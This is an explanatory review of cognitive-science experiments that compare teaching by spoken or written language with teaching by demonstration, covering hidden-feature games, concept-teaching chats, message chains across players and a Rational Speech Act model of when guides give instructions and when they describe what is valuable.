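The simulation makes it less likely that language did better in the human experiment only because participants already knew English. But it is limited as a replication because it varies something else. Sumers and colleagues made the logic of the rule more complicated while keeping eight types of object, whereas Yu and colleagues increased the number of things to value and kept the logic simple, with values always summed. Yu and colleagues' networks also needed thousands of games with each other to develop a code, so that code isn't much like a sentence that a stranger understands at first reading.

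### Evidence since then

No later study seems to have repeated the human comparison at several levels of complexity. The closest work either holds complexity constant or leaves out demonstration.

In a spatial memory experiment, *The Spatial Similarity Task* found no significant difference between people who received verbal instructions and people who trained without words (p = .264). This is consistent with telling and showing working equally well on easy material, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.5 to 15.7, so a sizeable effect is also possible.

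*Effects of verbal instruction vs. modelling on imitation and overimitation* (2021) compared telling with showing, using a puzzle box and a sequence of actions that included some useless ones. Children aged six to eight passed on the useless actions more faithfully after hearing instructions than after watching a demonstration, but adults showed no such difference. This higher fidelity is an advantage only when the lesson is worth preserving. For toolmaking experiments, Derex and Brand report in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales* that the benefits of teaching and language have not replicated consistently across types of tool, partly because how much each method helps learners varies with the tool's complexity.

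In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing language on complicated rules. They had 120 people play simple video games and discover the rules, some with written advice from an earlier player and some without. Human advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. It helped most in games with several hazards or with rules that were hard to work out by playing, and least in games that mainly tested motor skill. The study compared advice with learning alone, so it doesn't show whether watching a good player would have helped as much.

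A complicated rule gives language more of an advantage, but only if the teacher can describe the rule correctly. In one of the games where advice helped most, players had to find out what happens when they push different objects together. One player told his successor to push the blue objects into the orange one, but blue had to touch yellow. The researchers' artificial learner, which combined advice with its own experience, struggled to learn from human messages in this game because the descriptions were often imprecise.

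## What happens when the teacher cannot see what the learner sees?

A teacher can know which objects are good without being able to say what makes them good. For example, a colour-blind mushroom guide might recognise the poisonous kinds by their smell. A novice who watches him forage can notice that he never takes a blue one. But he can't tell her that blue ones are bad, and telling her to avoid the sour-smelling ones won't help if her sense of smell is worse than his. Telling should therefore depend on shared perception more than showing does. Sumers and colleagues designed the original 2020 version of the object-collecting game to test this prediction.

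### Hiding the shapes and colours

In that game, circles were good, triangles were worthless and squares were bad. The best objects, worth 8 to 10 points each, were circles of one colour, pink for half the players and yellow for the rest.

Teachers with full sight saw the learner's display next to a second display that showed the values, while teachers with partial sight saw only the values.

| | Pairs or solo players | Mean total score |
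|---|---|---|
| Solo players who saw the values | 56 | 168 |
| Demonstration, partial sight | 47 | 105 |
| Chat, full sight | 42 | 100 |
| Demonstration, full sight | 36 | 98 |
| Chat, partial sight | 39 | 59 |
| Solo players who saw only shapes and colours | 55 | 59 |

Chat pairs scored 41 points lower when the teacher couldn't see the features, which put them level with people who had no teacher. Demonstration pairs scored 7 points higher, but scores varied so much between pairs that this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between those two changes, about 48 points, is the interaction the researchers had predicted (p < .01).

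Even the most successful group closed only about two fifths of the gap between untaught players and players who saw the values, partly because the total includes the early rounds, before the teacher had much chance to teach.

The chat teachers with full sight mostly wrote about features. Shape and colour terms made up 24% of their words, compared with 2% for teachers with partial sight, who instead wrote about positions, order and exact numbers. One teacher with partial sight told his learner "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1". Another wrote "top left corner is the best", which was true only for that layout.

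The message about the first object could still help if the learner remembered what that object looked like. But she then had only one example and had to work out which of its features mattered, as she would after a demonstration. A chat teacher who couldn't see the features was in effect giving examples in words, which were harder to follow than an avatar moving around the map.

### Equal scores from different knowledge

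When teachers had full sight, chat and demonstration led to almost the same score, 100 and 98. To check whether the learners had also learned the same things, Sumers and colleagues inferred what learners knew from the corners they visited and the objects they collected in the last three rounds.

The researchers' model has 19 weights for each learner, one for each of the four colours, the three shapes and the twelve combinations of colour and shape. The value she places on an object, U, is the sum of the weights that apply to it, so the value of a pink circle is the sum of the weights for "pink", "circle" and "pink circle". Once she is in a corner, she collects each object with probability e^U / (1 + e^U), which is 50% for an object she values at 0, 88% for one she values at 2 and 95% for one she values at 3. A corner's value is the sum of its objects' values, each multiplied by the chance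 that she would collect that object, and she is more likely to visit a corner with a higher value. The researchers then searched for the weights that best explained her choices, with a penalty on every weight that differed from zero.

Three rounds provide only three choices of corner and about fifteen decisions to take or leave an object. That is little evidence for estimating 19 weights, so the group averages are more reliable than the estimates for any one learner.

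All groups of learners mistakenly gave some weight to pink on its own, even though pink triangles were worthless. Learners taught by demonstration gave more weight to circles in general than chat learners did (p < .01), but still less than they should have. Only chat learners whose teachers had full sight gave enough weight to pink circles specifically.

These differences fit the way people taught. A demonstrator who plays well takes every circle in his corner, so the learner can see that circles are good. But if he takes three circles and scores 18, she can't tell that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2. A chat teacher can name the pink circles. Many did so straight away but mentioned other useful facts, such as that triangles are worthless, much later or not at all. So demonstration taught learners more of the rule but less precisely, while chat taught them the most valuable part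 precisely. In this game the two kinds of knowledge happened to earn about the same number of points.

### The second experiment of 2023

Sumers and colleagues repeated the test in the second experiment of their 2023 paper, and 284 pairs finished it. As in the first experiment, each pair had either a simple or an intermediate rule. Some teachers could see the objects' colour, shape and fill, while others could see only where the good and bad objects were.

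Channel and sight again interacted clearly, this time in how many of the eight types learners could value correctly at the end (coefficient 0.34, p < .001, with each condition coded as 1 or −1). If hiding the features made no difference to demonstration, this coefficient would mean that hiding them cut chat learners' odds of a right answer to about a quarter of what they were. A chat learner who would have got seven types right would then get about five.

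Every group learned the simple rule well, but on the intermediate rule, only the learners whose chat teachers could see the features did well. Demonstration was already doing badly on the intermediate rule, which may be part of why hiding the features didn't harm it. This can't be the whole explanation, because demonstration worked on the simple rule whether or not the teacher could see the features, and its scores in the 2020 game were also fairly good in both cases.

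The chat pairs without features also learned more slowly. Even on the simple rule, they had lower total scores than either demonstration group. They knew the rule fairly well by the end, so they must have lost most of those points in the earlier rounds.

The teachers' vocabulary changed again. Those who could see the features wrote mainly about colour, shape and fill. The others wrote messages like "first 3 positive" and "top left the top 2 are negative". They also wrote more, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their poor results.

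A lack of capacity does not explain this either. One teacher who could not see the objects' features gave the value of every object in every round. On a map of twenty objects, each good or bad, that is 20 bits, more than any demonstrator could convey by steering an avatar for eight seconds. But to use the list, a learner has to match twenty positions to twenty objects and then work out what the good ones have in common. "Pink is good" contains far less information about that map, but it is all the learner needs for every later one.

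The researchers checked two less interesting explanations. Some teachers seem not to have understood that the learner's display differed from theirs, or only offered encouragement, but leaving those pairs out didn't change the results. The objects were also scattered in a way that made them awkward to describe by position, but the same pattern appeared in a follow-up with a more orderly layout.

### Missing words or missing knowledge?

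Sumers and colleagues conclude that language works by naming features that both the teacher and the learner can pick out. Their example is the chess rule "rooks move along rows and columns". A teacher without the word "rook" could say that the piece in the corner moves along rows and columns, but the learner wouldn't know which other pieces the rule applied to.

The change in vocabulary supports this explanation, but hiding the features took away the teacher's knowledge of the rule as well as his words for it. A teacher who sees only that certain objects are good can't know that pink is good, so he couldn't have stated the rule in any vocabulary. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need teachers like the colour-blind guide, who know a rule in terms of something the learner can't perceive. On either explanation, demonstration requires less from the teacher, who only has to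 know which objects are good.

Simply not knowing everything the other person can see does much less damage. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, had 83 pairs look at a grid of objects. The speaker typed a description of a target for the listener to click. In some rounds, curtains hid part of the grid from the speaker but not from the listener. Speakers used 1.25 more words on average in those rounds. They tended to add the target's texture or colour to its shape, even when no other object they could see had that shape.

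In that experiment the extra words were not strictly necessary, because no object behind a curtain had the same shape as the target. A second experiment by Hawkins and colleagues included ambiguous cases. For example, both partners could see a roll of tape, but only the listener could see a cassette tape. Listeners moved the hidden object about 51% of the time when the speaker had to send a scripted message such as "the tape", but 20% of the time when speakers chose their own words. So people can allow for a view they don't share if they can see something about the target that the listener can see too. The chat teachers without features could see only the target's position and value, and the learner couldn't see the value.

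### Easy to show and hard to watch

After the 2020 study, Sumers and colleagues suggested that showing and telling require different people to make the inferences. A demonstrator only has to do the task well, and the learner has to work out the reasons for the demonstrator's actions. A teacher who explains has to work out what the learner doesn't know and how to say it.

In 2023 they asked both players how difficult the game was. Most people found the simple rule easy. With the intermediate rule, the answers depended on the channel:

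| | Teachers | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, teacher sees the features | Easy | Easy |
| Chat, teacher doesn't see them | Hard | Hard |
| Demonstration, with or without the features | Easy | Hard |

The ratings support the researchers' suggestion about demonstration, but not their suggestion about telling. When the teacher could see the features, he didn't find the rule hard to explain and the learner found the game easy, probably because they both already had words like "filled" and "pink". When he couldn't see the features, he put in more effort, but this didn't reduce the effort she had to make.

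The mismatch in the demonstration groups could be a problem outside the laboratory. A teacher who finds showing easy has little reason to suspect that the learner finds it hard to follow, unless he watches what she does afterwards.

### Could better demonstrations have closed the gap?

Demonstrators may have found their job easy because most of them did little more than play the game. In the second experiment in the 2023 paper, 1,078 of the 1,430 demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the map. So one can object that Sumers and colleagues understate what showing can do, because they compared people trying to explain with people merely playing well.

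A demonstrator with a top score may still have been trying to teach, since he could have chosen the clearest of several equally good routes. But the demonstrations that fell short of the top score in the 2020 game show little sign of teaching. Sumers and colleagues searched them for deliberate strategies, such as collecting a single object to show what it was worth, and found no clear ones.

Other experiments show that people can adapt a demonstration to teach. Ho and colleagues put three possible goals on a small grid and told some participants which one held the reward. Reaching that goal would have revealed the answer, but participants asked to show it to a partner also took a route that pointed to it early, in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were only trying to reach it.

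Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, tested whether such demonstrations help human learners. New participants watched routes on the grid of safe and dangerous colours, either from people who were showing the task or from people who were only doing it, and judged whether each colour was safe. Watching someone show the task raised the odds of a correct judgement by about 50%. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by another 14%.

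Applying these figures to a different task is risky, but in the first experiment of 2023, the odds of a right answer on the intermediate rule were about 2.3 times as high with language as with demonstration. Raising the odds with demonstration by 50% would close roughly half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The objection is therefore some reason to think that language's advantage is smaller than it appears, but probably not that it is absent.

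Showing was also easier to do well on the grid, where there was less to convey. Ho and colleagues told the demonstrators which colours were safe and asked them to show exactly that, whereas demonstrators in the object-collecting game had to devise their own teaching strategies.

The objection is much weaker against the finding about hidden features. To choose an informative demonstration, a teacher has to know what the learner can see. A demonstrator who wants to show that colour matters and shape doesn't might collect a pink square and a pink triangle, but he can't plan this if all objects look alike to him. Demonstration still worked when the features were hidden because the demonstrators didn't need to see them to play well. If the demonstrators had been more skilful teachers, hiding the features would probably have harmed demonstration too, because they could no longer have done more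 than play well.

Even teachers who can see everything on the screen may not know what the learner is considering. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) told 20 people that a machine lights up when blocks B and E are on it together, and asked them to choose examples that would teach this to a newcomer. On average they gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence at 6 out of 7. Yet only half of the 200 learners then made at most one mistake when predicting what the machine would do. Some thought the distance between the blocks mattered, or that their letters had to spell a word.

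Most sets of examples were good enough for a learner that considered only simple rules. When Aboody and colleagues gave the 20 sets to an ideal learner that considered only single blocks and pairs, it found the rule from 15 of them. When it could consider more complicated combinations, it succeeded with only 5. In a second study, learners did better when the researchers first showed them how similar machines worked, so that they would know which kinds of rule to expect. One sentence, such as "it only matters which blocks are on the machine", might have had the same effect, though the study didn't test this.

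Training can also make people better at demonstrating. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on how to teach a robot a movement in eight demonstrations. The robot's performance improved by 89% on the skill the novices had practised teaching and by 70% on skills they hadn't. The demonstrations in the object-collecting game are therefore better evidence of what untrained people do than of what showing can achieve.

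### Learners who cannot ask

Telling was at a disadvantage too, because the chat ran only one way. A learner who didn't know which object "the first one" meant couldn't ask. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that this kept players from clearing up misunderstandings and agreeing on new terms.

When a teacher and learner can talk, hiding the learner's work from the teacher can slow them down considerably without causing many more mistakes. In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) asked one person, the director, to tell another how to build ten simple Lego models. When a low barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director, pairs took 194 seconds per model instead of 90 and used more than twice as many words. But they made only slightly more mistakes, with 7 faulty models out of 140 compared with 5 when the director could see the blocks.

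Ten other directors recorded their instructions for builders to use later. The builders could stop and rewind the tape, and the directors could think for as long as they liked before speaking, but 39% of the models were wrong. One recording led to mistakes in all ten models. When Clark and Krych gave it to a second builder, he got nine wrong, so the mistakes probably came from the instructions.

A chat teacher without features was worse off than these directors, because he could neither see what the learner saw nor hear from her. Two-way chat might have helped, since a learner who was unsure about hollow blue objects could have pointed one out by its position and asked whether it was good. Together they had enough information to find the rule, because she could see the features and he could see the values. But the Lego study doesn't show that this would have worked, because its directors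 and builders had shared words for the colours and sizes of the blocks even with the barrier in place.

Demonstrators would benefit from questions as well. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people teach a robot to carry a mug of coffee across a table while keeping it upright, close to the table and away from people and electronics. In one condition, the robot explains which part of the task it doesn't understand, and the researchers ask the person to demonstrate just that part as specifically as possible. In the object-collecting game, a demonstrator had to guess from the objects the learner collected what she had misunderstood. If he couldn't see the objects' features, he could tell that she had made a mistake but not what had misled her.

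## What do teachers put into words?

Teachers who can see the same features as the learner and can write freely mostly talk about kinds of object. In the original object-collecting game, Sumers and colleagues found that chat teachers with full sight almost never mentioned a particular object.

The mushroom guide can likewise talk about one mushroom, every spotted mushroom, or foraging as a whole, as in "take your time". In the object-collecting game, a learner could not ask her teacher for more or less detail.

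### Explaining an invented species

In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) let both the teacher and the student talk. They recruited 224 people for an online game in which the teacher learns a Boolean concept from examples and then explains it to the student. Each round has an invented species with a nonsense name, such as "morseth" or "zorb". The teacher gets a grid of 50 pictures of flowers, bugs, birds, fish or trees and clicks on each one to find out whether it belongs to the species.

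Each of the 50 concepts was a rule about the creatures' yes-or-no features. One species consisted of bugs without wings, and another of flowers with purple petals or thorns. The rules came in five kinds: a single feature, two features joined by "and", two joined by "or", and two kinds that mixed "and" with "or". Each pair played five rounds, one for each kind.

When the teacher is ready, the two meet in a chatroom. They can talk freely, and only the student can end the conversation. Both then sort the same 50 new creatures, separately and without access to the chat. Their bonus depends on the sum of their scores, so the teacher gains nothing by withholding information.

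The students had seen no labelled creatures, yet they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, a difference of between two and three creatures out of 50. They also did well on the concepts that teachers had learned well and badly on the others (r = .88 across the 50 concepts).

Students tended to repeat their own teacher's mistakes. On average, a student and her teacher gave different answers for 11.1 of the 50 creatures. The average rose to 13.5 when Chopra and colleagues matched students with other people who had taught the same concept, and to 19.9 with teachers picked from the whole experiment. So most of the agreement came from learning the same concept, and a student agreed with her own teacher on a little over two more creatures. Some of that extra agreement can occur without copying, because two people who both do badly will sometimes be wrong about the same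 creature by chance. But we would expect students to agree more with their own teacher if teachers pass on the rule as they understand it, even when they misunderstand it.

Learning from language also took about 57 seconds less per concept than learning from examples, but the study's procedure may explain much of the difference. Teachers had to click on all 50 creatures, which would take 50 seconds at one second per click. For the chat, the researchers counted only the time from when someone started typing a message to when they sent it, so they left out reading time. Chopra and colleagues say the time difference needs further study.

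The experiment also doesn't show that telling works better than showing, because nobody demonstrated anything. The teachers learned from labelled pictures, most of them chosen at random, whereas a demonstrator can choose examples with the learner in mind. In the necklace experiment, Ham and colleagues found that learners did better with examples chosen this way than with random ones. The 5.3 points measure how much of the teacher's knowledge failed to reach the student, but we can't tell from them whether a demonstration would have lost more.

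### "They have saber teeth"

The pairs sent 2,763 messages about the concepts, nearly two thirds of them in the discussion after the teacher's opening explanation. About half of the 2,763 were general statements, either generics or quantified statements. A *generic* attributes a property to a kind without indicating how many members have it, as in "they have saber teeth". A *quantified statement* indicates at least roughly how many members have the property, as in "some will have wings".

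Generics made up 35% of the messages about single-feature rules, and quantified statements made up 21%. The shares were almost the same for "and" rules. For "or" rules, quantified statements were more common than generics (26% versus 21%), probably because a generic would mislead. If a species includes flowers with purple petals as well as flowers with thorns, "they have thorns" is wrong about some of them, while "some have thorns" is true.

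Neither kind of statement is a full definition. "They have saber teeth" leaves open whether a creature without them can belong, and whether every creature with them belongs. A student needs both answers to sort creatures, and in this game she could ask for them.

Chopra and colleagues stress that teachers mostly chose to generalise, although nobody had asked them to. The teachers could instead have told the student what to click on, as a few did ("so click on the teeth!"), or reported what they had seen, as in "75% of what I clicked on was a zorb".

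General statements depend on the teacher having a word for the feature. On a few concepts, students fell far behind their teachers, and the researchers traced this to a small number of teachers who wrote odd descriptions. One described the wingless bugs as "like a worm". Another, whose flowers had purple petals or thorns, wrote of "sharp edge branches and some tails". Most other teachers of these concepts used the words "wings" and "thorns". Unlike the chat teachers with partial sight in the object-collecting game, these two could see the feature, but their students still had to guess what they meant. The two teachers may also have been confused about the rule itself.

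### Praise, description and correction

In Chopra's game, teachers explained each concept once, before the student had tried anything. Teaching over several rounds looks different, because the teacher can react to what the learner does. The words-only version of the object-collecting game produced 1,040 rounds of such teaching from 104 pairs. Sumers and colleagues trained a program on hand-labelled messages and used it to sort the teachers' feedback into three forms:

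| Form | Share of rounds | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | 63% | "Keep it up excellent" | What the learner just did |
| Descriptive | 34% | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | The worth of a feature |
| Imperative | 6% | "Top left would have been better" | What the learner should have done |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round.

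Praise and criticism were common, and they can add to what the learner already knew from seeing her score. A score of 12 doesn't show whether 30 was available in another corner. The teacher could see every value, so the learner can infer from "not a good move" that she missed something better, but not what it was. She has to look back at the five or so objects she collected and work out which features lowered her score, much as she would after a demonstration.

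Teachers started by describing features and moved to praise as their learners' scores improved. Educational researchers call this *scaffolding*, where the teacher gives a lot of help at first and withdraws it as the learner needs it less. Teachers went back to describing in the sixth round, when learners scored poorly on that layout. This suggests that they hadn't moved to praise just because they were bored or had nothing left to say.

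Learners improved over the ten rounds, and once a learner knows the rule, the teacher has little left to describe. The share of descriptions would probably have been higher with a harder rule or a slower learner, so the 63% doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer praise to explanation.

The game's design is also a big reason for the 6% figure for imperatives. A learner could choose among 124 combinations of a corner and the objects in it, and describing the best one takes many words. All the teachers who gave imperatives named only a corner. They did so after the round was over, and the layout wouldn't come back, so the learner could use the correction only as a clue to what made that corner good. Corrections might well be more useful to a teacher whose learner faces the same layout again.

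### Messages passed down a chain of players

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) used ten simple video games to study what people write about tasks that take more explaining than a table of points for colours and shapes. The objects in the games are coloured blocks, and players know only which keys to press. They have to discover which blocks are deadly, which they can push and how to win. In one game the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters, and in another the player has to push boxes into holes without getting them stuck.

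The 80 players formed ten chains of eight. Each had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player in the chain, who could read it before and during play. That player could then edit the message and pass it on. Part of each player's bonus depended on how well the next player did.

The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more levels than the one before, so the eighth completed between ten and eleven more than the first. Later players also needed fewer key-presses to finish a level. Since almost all the players were new to the games, the messages are the only likely source of the improvement.

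The researchers compared the chains with people from an earlier experiment who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average individual in about the same number of lives. The games that took chains a long time to learn also took individuals a long time (r = 0.87). Eight strangers with two lives each therefore did about as well as one person with sixteen, who could remember everything they had tried. The chains did this even though each new player started again from the first level, while the individuals carried on from the level they had reached. But the individuals may not have been learning as fast as they could, because with unlimited lives they had less reason to avoid losing one.

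The messages grew from a median of two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. About 80% of the editing, counted in characters, consisted of additions. Players who had done well made more changes than players who had done badly, which made the chains robust. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had finished, but the message often survived, and the next player could do well again. Because players edited an existing message, the results depend on the editable record as well as on language. Tessler and colleagues say they can't be sure that knowledge would build up in the same way if every player had to write a message from scratch.

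### From rules of the game to strategy

Tessler and colleagues used a language model, GPT-3, to sort the 3,994 sentences by content. Its labels matched human labels on 78.5% of a test set, so the main trends are informative, but small differences between categories mean little.

| Content | Example | Change over the generations |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics (how the game works) | "You cannot move purple blocks." | Fewer new statements |
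| What to do | "Try to get the yellow block." | Fewer new statements |
| Dangers and goals | "You die if you touch one of the moving squares." | Most common in the first generation |
| Abstract strategy | "Be careful not to box yourself in." | Tended to increase |
| Ignorance or personal experience | "Not sure, was unsuccessful." | Fewer |

Most of the messages were statements about dynamics or about what to do, in roughly equal numbers. Tessler and colleagues call these sentences concrete because they refer to things in the game, but they are still general. For example, "You cannot move purple blocks" applies to every purple block on every level.

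This also complicates the distinction between instructions and descriptions. One player wrote "Avoid pink & orange blocks", which is an instruction because it names an action. But it applies to a kind of object, so it is as useful on a new level as "pink and orange blocks are bad". The mushroom guide could likewise say "never pick a blue one". An instruction like "pick the spotted red one" is limited because he means it for a single patch.

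Later players wrote about strategy after earlier ones had covered the basics. A player who inherits a good account of which blocks kill can use his two lives to learn finer points, such as how to avoid trapping himself. Statements about dynamics and about what to do were associated with the largest gains for the next player. Abstract strategy was associated with a smaller gain, and message length made no further difference. These are correlations, and good players wrote more of the useful kinds of sentence, so it is unclear which sentences caused the gains.

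Very few sentences mentioned winning or losing outright, but counting by message suggests that people do usually say what is valuable. Colas and colleagues, who used similar games, found that 74% of human messages included something about how to lose, 64% something about how to win, and 88% something about dynamics. The counts differ because one sentence is enough to tell a player that the moving squares kill, while explaining how six colours of block affect each other takes many more.

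### When there is no word yet

People start with particulars when the thing worth talking about has no name, unlike purple blocks or saber teeth. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one person typed building instructions to another, who placed domino-shaped blocks on a grid. Each of the twelve scenes contained two four-block towers, drawn from the same set of three.

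In the 49 pairs analyzed, instructors began by describing each scene block by block. One instructor first wrote "two blocks placed horizontally side by side. one spot from left". By the last repetition, the same instructor wrote "upside down U one spot from left". Across all pairs, references to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per scene, and references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1, out of a possible two. Misplaced blocks fell from about one per scene to almost none.

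In a second experiment, 20 pairs used recorded speech and gestures to build towers from three Lego blocks. Maeda and colleagues could see where in each message the general word appeared. In the first round, instructors usually explained the blocks one at a time and named the whole shape near the end, in effect defining the word. Later they began with the name. Instructors used the most words for the one tower that didn't look like a letter, which they called a "T", a "cross" or occasionally a "tree". The difference in length between this description and the others shrank with repetition.

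Words that a pair develops together may not work for anyone else. In the typing experiment, the vocabularies of different pairs became more different over the session. A newcomer who reads "long C" without having built one has to guess what it means. The experiment shows how people shift to more abstract descriptions when they explain what to build. The towers had no values attached, so this finding may not carry over to explaining what is good.

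Still, it suggests why teachers in the other experiments could generalise from the start. They had shared words for the features, and the learner would meet new cases. Detail is more useful when the learner faces only the present case. *How²* (2025) examines this trade-off for software agents that ask how to do something in a game. An agent can carry out an answer like "move from I12 to A1 with quantity 1" immediately, but the slots and quantities will differ next time. *How²* therefore expected such complete answers to help most at once and to be the hardest to reuse. The teachers' answers were written to fixed designs, however, so the study examines what each level of detail is good for, not which level people choose.

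### What teachers leave out

A teacher who speaks in general terms also has to decide which generalisations to mention. In the words-only game, teachers often left out whether a thing was good or bad, and just said "pink circles" or "top left" to mean that these were good. They also tended to mention the features that mattered and leave out the rest. Sumers and colleagues built an artificial learner that assumed both habits, and it learned more from people's messages than a version that took them literally. The omissions therefore carried information, but only for a learner that made these assumptions.

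Teachers in that game rarely described what was bad, but players of the video games mentioned losing more often than winning. The stakes probably explain the difference. A learner who could visit only one corner mainly needed to know which one was best, and a bad object there only lowered her score. In most of the video games, she could lose a life by touching the wrong block.

Teachers often leave things out deliberately. The psychologist Hyowon Gweon told Stanford News (2017) that adults frequently omit information when they talk to children because it is unnecessary, redundant or too hard. These are good reasons if the teacher correctly judges what the learner already knows or can handle. Teachers can misjudge this without noticing, as Aboody and colleagues found in the experiment with the blocks and the machine. Those teachers used examples, but someone who explains in words can just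 as easily forget to rule out an idea that only a newcomer would have.

Colas and colleagues found similar gaps in written advice. In a fast shooting game, players frequently failed to mention important mechanics they had discovered. They may have thought these mechanics were obvious, or been too busy shooting to think of explaining them. Another 11% of messages contained errors, and an error in a general statement can do lasting harm. In one game, a player read that green blocks were dangerous when they were harmless. He avoided them for his first three attempts, so he had no chance to find out that the advice was wrong. Other players touched them about five times over the same period.

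It is less clear how much the omissions hurt human learners. Colas and colleagues also gave some players advice written by their artificial learner, which was more comprehensive than people's advice. It helped a little more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .26). People's messages contained things that the program's didn't, such as analogies ("orange is like terminator") and tips on how to approach the game ("take time to look for safe patterns"), and these may have made up for some of the gaps. The players also had several lives to discover what the message had left out, so fuller advice might matter more where a single mistake has serious consequences.

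## When do people give an instruction, and when do they describe what is valuable?

A guide who takes a novice to a single mushroom patch can tell her which mushroom to pick. If she will forage alone for the rest of the week, he may do better to explain which features are good, even if that makes her first pick less certain. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues modeled this trade-off and tested the model on people.

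The key variable in the model is the *horizon*, H, the number of picks the novice will make after the guide has spoken. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. He is supervising her only pick when H = 1, but she makes most of her picks on her own when H is large.

### A learner who takes words literally

The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose words for their effect on a listener. The model starts with the literal learner. Let *s* be the patch, let *a* be a mushroom in it, let *u* be what the guide says, and let *w* be the table of points. *R*(*a*, *w*) is the worth of mushroom *a* under *w*.

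As before, the literal learner follows an instruction if she can and otherwise picks at random, while a description makes her discard the tables that contradict it:

L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise

P(w) is her belief in table w before he speaks, which is the same for all 15,625 tables with weights from −2 to 2. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so her beliefs still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. She then works out R̄(a, u), the average worth of mushroom a over the tables that remain, and picks it with probability

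π(a | u, s) ∝ exp(β_L · R̄(a, u))

The number β_L measures how reliably she takes the mushroom she thinks is best. Sumers and colleagues set it to 3.

Suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one. After hearing "spots are worth 1", the listener expects 1 point from the spotted mushroom and 0 from the other two, because she doesn't know what their features are worth and the possible values average zero. With β_L = 3, she takes the spotted one 91% of the time.

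### A guide who cares about her score

In the usual version of the framework, the speaker wants the listener to believe the truth, and the value of an utterance is ln L₀(w* | u), the logarithm of the belief she ends up placing in the true state w*. Sumers and colleagues replaced this with the points she collects. At the patch in front of them, she can expect

U_present(u | s, w) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w)

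where the sum runs over the mushrooms in the patch. For the later patches, the guide averages the same quantity over every patch s′ she might come to, weighted by its probability P(s′):

U_future(u | w) = Σ P(s′) · U_present(u | s′, w)

One of her H picks happens at the visible patch and the other H − 1 happen elsewhere, so her average score per pick is

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

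The guide then chooses utterance u with probability S₁(u | w, s, H) ∝ exp(β_S · U), where β_S measures how reliably he chooses the most useful utterance.

### Four things to say at one patch

The instruction "pick the spotted red one" earns the listener 1 point at the guide's patch. Of the 84 possible later patches, 28 contain a spotted red mushroom and again earn her 1 point. At the other 56, she picks at random among kinds worth −1/8 on average. The future value of the instruction is therefore (28 × 1 − 56 × 1/8) / 84 = 0.25.

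"Green is worth 2" is no help at a patch without green mushrooms. She picks at random and can expect (1 − 1 − 2)/3 = −0.67. But 64 of the 84 patches have at least one green mushroom, and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average. Allowing for the occasional slip, she averages 1.28 at later patches. Working out two more descriptions in the same way gives these average scores per pick:

| What the guide says | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 | Very long horizon |
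|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.28 |

The instruction is best at H = 1, but with one more patch, "spots are worth 1" does better. "Green is worth 2" overtakes the instruction at H = 3 and is the best of the four from H = 4. No other instruction would beat it in the long run. The best alternative instruction, "pick the spotted green one", averages only 0.75, because two thirds of patches have no such mushroom.

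In the paper's example, the simulated guide first directs the learner to a spotted red mushroom, then says what blue is worth, and finally says what green is worth. At the patch used here, "blue is worth −2" is never clearly the best thing to say, because the learner must still choose at random between a good red mushroom and a bad one.

The guide chooses probabilistically, so his preference shifts gradually as H increases. Suppose he can say only "pick the spotted red one" or "green is worth 2". With β_S = 3, the value the researchers used for the human data, he gives the instruction 99% of the time at H = 1 and 26% at H = 4.

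Descriptions do almost as well as instructions at H = 1, but only because the patches are so small. Among three mushrooms, the best one often has a feature the others lack, so describing that feature singles it out. Across all 84 patches, instructions can earn the novice 1.75 on average, as much as she could earn if she knew the whole table. In a simulation with the same points in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), an ideal speaker who could only describe reached 1.67, although about half of his descriptions were false. If all nine kinds grew in one patch, an instruction would still lead her to the best one, worth 3, while "green is worth 2" would leave her choosing among three green mushrooms worth 2 on average.

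### The foraging experiment

To see whether people make the same trade-off, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to act as mushroom guides, each advising 28 tourists. The screen showed one patch in full and zero, one or three hidden patches that the tourist would visit afterwards, so H was 1, 2 or 4. Participants used drop-down menus to choose one of nine instructions or one of 16 descriptions. The researchers had cut the descriptions from 30 by removing red, solid and the value 0, so that describing would take no more work than instructing. Participants never found out what the tourists picked.

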